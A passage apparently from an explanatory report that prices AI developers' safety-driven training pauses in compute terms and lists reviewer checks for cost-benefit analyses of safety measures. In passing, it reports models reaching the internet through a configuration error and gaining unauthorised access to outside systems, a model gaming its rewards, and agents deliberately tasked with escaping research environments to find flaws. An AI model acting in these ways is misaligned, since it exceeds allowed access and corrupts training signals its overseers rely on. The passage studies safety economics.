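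In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

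Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several smaller things the company gave up. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. After discovering in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said its six-week training delay in November was unrelated to any incident.

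The trend-delay formula converts these pauses into compute. At the illustrative fivefold growth rate, a complete two-week stop equals a compute cost of 6.4%, slightly more than in the more expensive version of the running case. An 11-day stop equals 5% and a six-week stop 20%. A company that can stop for two weeks to fix its security can presumably survive a 6% compute cost.

But OpenAI's first pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, so the equivalent loss of compute was probably well below 6.4%. On the other hand, the largest run waited much longer than two weeks, and some research had to move to new systems before restarting.

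A pause also happens once, while an efficiency penalty affects every run that uses the measure. OpenAI had working models to study during its pauses, and the flaws it fixed would have endangered later runs too, whereas a developer that loses 13 days to slower training learns nothing extra from the delay.

The pauses may also have reduced OpenAI's lead by less than a unilateral measure would have. In the illustrative race, stopping completely for two weeks while its rival carried on would have lowered OpenAI's chance of finishing first by 4.6 percentage points. But Anthropic held back some of its own training that same summer. According to InfoCom, OpenAI still described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and said it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

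The comparison also doesn't show that either company considers a 6% measure worthwhile. OpenAI paused after security incidents, as did Anthropic in the summer. Anthropic's rollback in February and freeze in April followed faults it had found in its own training. Neither company published an estimate of how much these steps lowered the risk. A data filter against a danger nobody has yet seen is much easier to put off than a response to an incident or a known fault.

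### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should first check whether the analysis treats a relative reduction in risk as an absolute one. If the baseline risk is 1%, a 5% relative reduction lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, so reading it as five percentage points makes the benefit a hundred times too large. This mistake is easy to spot because the measure would then remove more risk than exists.

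Double counting is harder to see, because each item looks reasonable by itself. Suppose an analyst assumes that the 1% version both leaves the model 2.3 days behind the trend and delays its release by 2.3 days. The total of 4.6 days exceeds the 3.7-day delay that a developer adopting alone can accept at a 1% baseline risk, so the mistake turns a yes into a no. A reviewer can catch this by asking when the model will come out, how good it will be and how much it will cost, with and without the measure.

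Leaving out the rival usually makes adoption look better than it is. In the running case, suppose one developer adopts the 6% version and accepts the delay, at a 10% baseline risk. The result is a net gain of 1,152 in a million when the lost lead is ignored, but a net loss of 1,917 in a million when it is counted. An analysis that doesn't mention competitors may still be right if the developer rents chips and finishes on time, but the analyst should state that assumption.

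A baseline risk given without a date can be wrong by a factor of seven or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for slow progress is a 2% risk by 2100, which is only about 0.27% over ten years if the yearly risk is constant. For a developer that adopts alone and accepts the delay, the 1% version is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk is at least 0.42%, so an analyst who used 2% as the ten-year figure would wrongly approve it.

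Finally, a reviewer should check that the analyst has counted only what the new measure adds to the safeguards already in place. The four measures in the earlier budget example together removed 19.2% of the risk for 7% of compute, an average of 2.7% for each 1%. But once the filter was in place, training the model to refuse biology requests removed only 1.6% for each 1%. An analyst who used the average would overstate the value of this refusal training by about 70%. To prevent this mistake, HSE tells companies to measure both the risk and the sacrifice from the present situation.
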